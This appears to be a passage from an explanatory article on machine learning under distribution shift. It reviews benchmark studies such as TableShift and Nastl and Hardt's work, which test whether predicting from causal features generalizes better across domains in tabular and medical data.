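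The most direct check is to diagnose a random sample of those people. Out of 1,000 people, the clinic in the first example turns away 17 with the symptom. Eight of them are sick, again 47%, as expected if only the symptom affects admission. The case-control study leaves out 80 people with the symptom, all of them well.

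## How causally chosen predictors perform on real data

In most applications, nobody can confirm the causal graph, rule out hidden common causes or check who is missing from the data. Researchers can still test whether predicting from likely causes works better in new domains, and on tabular survey data and medical records it mostly doesn't.

### A benchmark of natural shifts

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a natural split into source and target domains. One task is to predict diabetes, with white survey respondents as the source domain and all other respondents as the target. Another is to predict whether students at a new school will answer a question correctly. They compared 19 methods, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for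 changes of domain, and found that none consistently beat the ordinary ones.

The accuracy of the best tuned tree model fell by 1.3 percentage points (income) to 34.5 percentage points (student answers) between source and target. Across tasks and methods, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Source accuracy and the change in P(Y) together explained 99% of the variance in target accuracy.

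The domains may still have differed by more than target shift. Gardner and colleagues say that almost all real shifts mix changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X) in unknown proportions. They did not test the corrections for target shift described earlier, which need unlabelled target data. The label-shift methods they ran had no target data, so during training they could only guard against unfavourable changes in P(Y), and they did not close the gap.

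*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports that an empirical analysis by Liu and others (2023) suggests addressing changes in P(Y | X) by collecting further features that make this distribution more stable across domains, which improves accuracy in new ones.

### Causal features against all features

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 14 of the TableShift tasks and added two, on health-care use and household poverty. They sorted each task's features by hand, using published research, official sources and a medical practitioner's advice.

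Nastl and Hardt counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. Their wider list of "arguably causal" features added those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome might also affect them. In five tasks, they also identified "anti-causal" features, which the outcome almost certainly affects.

| Task | Source domain | Target domain | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
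|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other respondents | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| High income | Other US regions | New England | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Hypertension | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| Death in hospital | Other insurance | Medicare | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |

The strict lists are short. The one for income contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. It leaves out education because people also need income to pay for it.

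Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. They tried 50 settings of each method on each list and chose among them by accuracy in the source domain. The results were one-sided:

- Models with all features had the highest accuracy in both domains in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error.
- The wider list did at least as well as the strict one in all 16 tasks, again within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models with the strict list often did little more than predict the commoner outcome.
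- The loss of accuracy between domains was significantly smaller with all features than with the strict list in seven tasks. The strict list had the smaller loss only for death in hospital, where it predicted the same outcome for everyone.
- Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved target accuracy in all five tasks that had them, although in two of these tasks the anti-causal features did extremely badly on their own.

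In the target domain, the plotted accuracies span roughly one percentage point for diabetes and about 20 for income.

Accuracy is also a crude measure when an outcome is rare. A model that predicted no diabetes for anyone would lose 4.7 points of accuracy between the two domains, slightly more than the 4.5 points the tuned tree model lost in TableShift. Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for each class, and reached the same conclusions.

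Gardner and colleagues included a task only if the performance of well-tuned ordinary models differed significantly between the two domains, so the choice of tasks did not favour these models.

### Feature lists, invariance penalties and graphs

A list of causes, unlike a causal graph with domain nodes, does not show which effects of Y are safe to use, such as the test in the billing example, or whether the domain acts directly on Y. The study by Nastl and Hardt is therefore evidence against the rule of thumb "predict from the direct causes" more than against reusing known mechanisms. Even in theory, that rule only minimizes the worst-case error.

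Nastl and Hardt separately tested five methods that look for invariance across source domains. One, invariant risk minimization (IRM), transforms the features so that the same final classifier is best in every source domain. Another, risk extrapolation, penalizes differences in error between source domains. None of the five improved on standard models trained on the wider list in any of the eight tasks that had enough source domains for these methods. These experiments test whether invariance among the sources extends to the target. The mouse counterexample showed that it may not, even when the outcome's mechanism is stable.

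Algorithms for learning causes from the data rarely found any. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only the features common to every feature set that is invariant across the source domains, found causes in one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which relies on independence tests, found some in four of 14. For unemployment, it identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, though this is surely an effect.

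Three experiments described earlier come closer to testing the claim about graphs. The Wi-Fi and remote-sensing tests showed large gains and the mouse test did not, but none of the three had a confirmed causal graph.

The causal direction is clearer in the laboratory device with lights and sensors, because a lamp affects a light sensor and not the reverse. Conditionally invariant features greatly reduced the error there, but a model trained only on a few labelled target records did slightly better.

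### Hidden common causes as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ordinary models, and of using all features, to hidden common causes whose distribution changes between domains. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. When the distribution of such a cause changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change together, as in the earlier coin example.

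In one simulation, Y increases with X within every domain, but a regression on the pooled data gives the opposite trend. Adding summary statistics of X for each domain corrects the direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden cause improves predictions further.

Reddy and colleagues looked for such shifts in real data by estimating the mutual information between the domain and the other variables in eight TableShift datasets. Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent. They found all four kinds of change in every dataset and treat this as a sign of hidden common causes.

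That inference is weak because all four distributions can change without any hidden common cause if the disease is more common at a second hospital and that hospital uses a different test.

Some of the estimates are also impossible. With E for the domain, the estimates of I(Y; E | X), which measures the change in P(Y | X), lie between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the datasets. But no variable can carry more than one bit of information about a yes-or-no outcome. The four measures must also satisfy

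I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y)

because both sides equal the information that X and Y together carry about the domain. For hospital readmission, the left side is 2.13 and the right side 0.18. If the other three estimates are correct, I(Y; E | X) is only about 0.08.

The theory has a similar gap. Reddy and colleagues derive that when there is a hidden common cause, a good predictor should learn the relation between features and outcome within each domain instead of a single invariant relation. When X causes Y, the derivation assumes that X carries at least as much information about the domain once Y is known as it did before. D-separation can't justify this assumption, because it shows which dependences can exist but not how strong they are. In the example where the coin lands on 1 in 50% of source cases and 80% of target cases, X carries 0.045 bits of information about the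 domain if both domains are equally common, but only 0.012 bits once Y is known. X does not cause Y in that example, but adding a very weak effect of X on Y would barely change these numbers, so the assumption can fail even when X causes Y.

Their comparison of Nastl and Hardt's feature lists is more informative. The table shows accuracy in the target domain, averaged over several datasets and five random settings of each method. Group DRO minimizes the largest error among the source domains.

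| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For boosted trees, 6.8 of the 7.1 points gained over the strict list come from features that may well be causes. In three of the five rows, the wider list does slightly better than all features. Much of the gap that Nastl and Hardt report therefore probably comes from how short the strict lists are. However, the outcome may affect some features on the wider list, so that list isn't a clean test of direct causes either.

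### Were the causal labels wrong?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute that these results count against causal theory. They use Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between domains. In the income task, this relation changes a lot for race and place of birth, which are on the causal list, and barely changes for many non-causal features. They conclude that the causal and non-causal labels are wrong or that there are hidden common causes.

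A third possibility is that the list is correct but the measurement covers only one cause at a time. Suppose that 60% of older smokers and 20% of older non-smokers have a disease. If a quarter of older people smoke in the source domain and three quarters in the target domain, the share of older people with the disease rises from 30% to 50%. The relation between age and disease changes even though the mechanism, which depends on both age and smoking, stays the same.

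If causal features predicted worse only because some features were wrongly labeled as causal or non-causal, some other subset should beat the full set. Nastl and Hardt removed features from the causal list one at a time, and also drew 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. They found subsets that did significantly better than the full set only in the student task. For income, this is weak evidence, because 500 draws cover a tiny fraction of the roughly 8 million possible subsets. But predicting high lead levels in children's blood involves only seven features, which form 128 subsets, so the draws could cover nearly all of them.

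In the student task, every subset that did better left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding. This skill clearly affects whether the answer is right, so the exception does not support the use of causal lists. The mix of skills differs greatly between the source and target schools, and models may have learned too little about skills that were rare in the source data.

### Were the shifts too mild?

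A feature that is not a cause can be worth using until its relation to the outcome changes a great deal. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation:

y = ax + s·b·r + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. Let a and b be 1, let r be a single feature, and let x, r and the noise be independent with variance 1. In the target domain, a model that uses only x has an average squared error of 1 + s², while one that uses both features has an error of 1 + (1 − s)². If s stays at 1, the errors are 2 and 1. If s reverses to −1, they are 2 and 5. The model with both features has the lower error as long as s is above one half.

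The simulation shows how strong a reversal must be, but it is an odd model of causal theory because, if its equation is read causally, r is a cause of y and the mechanism of y changes.

Nastl and Hardt varied the size of the shift in simulations with a specified graph. Predictors using all features did best unless the shift was strong and affected only the effects of the outcome, in which case those using only the causal features did better.

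If real shifts are mild, models that do better in the source domain should usually do better in the target domain too. The correlation in TableShift fits this prediction, but it pools different tasks, so part of it may only reflect that some tasks are easier in both domains. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) reports no strong positive correlation in benchmarks where misleading relations reverse.

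Mild shifts do not explain why models with causal features lost so much accuracy between domains. If the features included all the causes of Y and the mechanism of Y were unchanged, a well-trained model's error could change only because the mix of people did. The datasets include outcomes for both domains, so researchers could test those assumptions by comparing how common the outcome is in each domain among people with the same causal feature values.

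Nastl and Hardt offer another theoretical explanation, arguing that if every domain is a positive reweighting of the others, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them. This is true under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the features. Under target shift, the weights depend on the outcome, so the best classification can change, as it did for patients with a positive test in the first target-shift example.

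### Missing causes and changed mechanisms

If the data omit some causes, non-causal features related to the missing causes should improve predictions. Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time and found several whose removal clearly reduced target accuracy. These included marital status and employer health insurance for predicting income, state of residence for hypertension, and the hospital for sepsis. All plausibly reflect unrecorded social or economic conditions, or differences between groups of patients. In slides for the 2026 conference version of their paper, Reddy and colleagues describe such features as helping to approximate invariance.

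This evidence is only suggestive because a useful stand-in also improves predictions in the source domain. It would be stronger if adding the stand-ins also made P(Y | X) more similar across domains.

In some tasks, the mechanism of the outcome probably changes between domains. The two hypertension domains differ in body weight, which Nastl and Hardt name as an influence on hypertension. The domain node therefore points directly at Y, so no separating set exists. Adding weight category to the features would not help, because the source data contain no overweight patients from whom to learn its effect.

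Food stamps are another example. Reddy and colleagues note that states have different eligibility rules, which affect who receives food stamps among households with the same income. The mechanism of Y therefore changes between states, whether or not there is also a hidden common cause.

Nastl and Hardt conclude more broadly that the assumptions behind causal prediction are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. They compare this with education research, where smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. The hypertension and food-stamp tasks support their view, although the short lists probably explain much of the difference in accuracy.

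### Where causal knowledge may still help

For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues work out when a few labelled target records are enough to choose among feature sets that might be invariant. Their procedure has two stages:

1. On half of the labelled target records, fit a model with all features, and discard every source model whose predictions differ too much from it.
2. On the other half, combine the remaining source models, discard those far from the combination, and repeat until nothing changes.

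If no source model remains after the first stage, the procedure returns the model trained on target data alone. This protects against negative transfer, where using source data makes predictions worse.

The benefit depends on the margin, which is the gap in target error between the best candidate and the others. With n labelled target records, the procedure needs a margin of order log(number of candidates) / n, plenty of source data and a limited change in P(X). Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably exploit smaller margins, even with unlimited source data. With 100 records, the procedure can distinguish errors that differ by about 1/100, ignoring constants and the logarithm, while ordinary cross-validation may need a difference of about 1/10. In linear causal models, large changes in mechanisms produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when domains differ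 strongly.

Nastl and Hardt point to two medical cases of this kind. In one, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were unlikely to die and could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma appeared low-risk only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A researcher who included treatment in the graph would see that their low death rate need not carry over to patients treated at home.

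In the other case, researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate. Models remained surprisingly accurate if experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. The grouping may have helped because it drew on causal knowledge, or only because it corrected for a change in how the hospital recorded the same facts.
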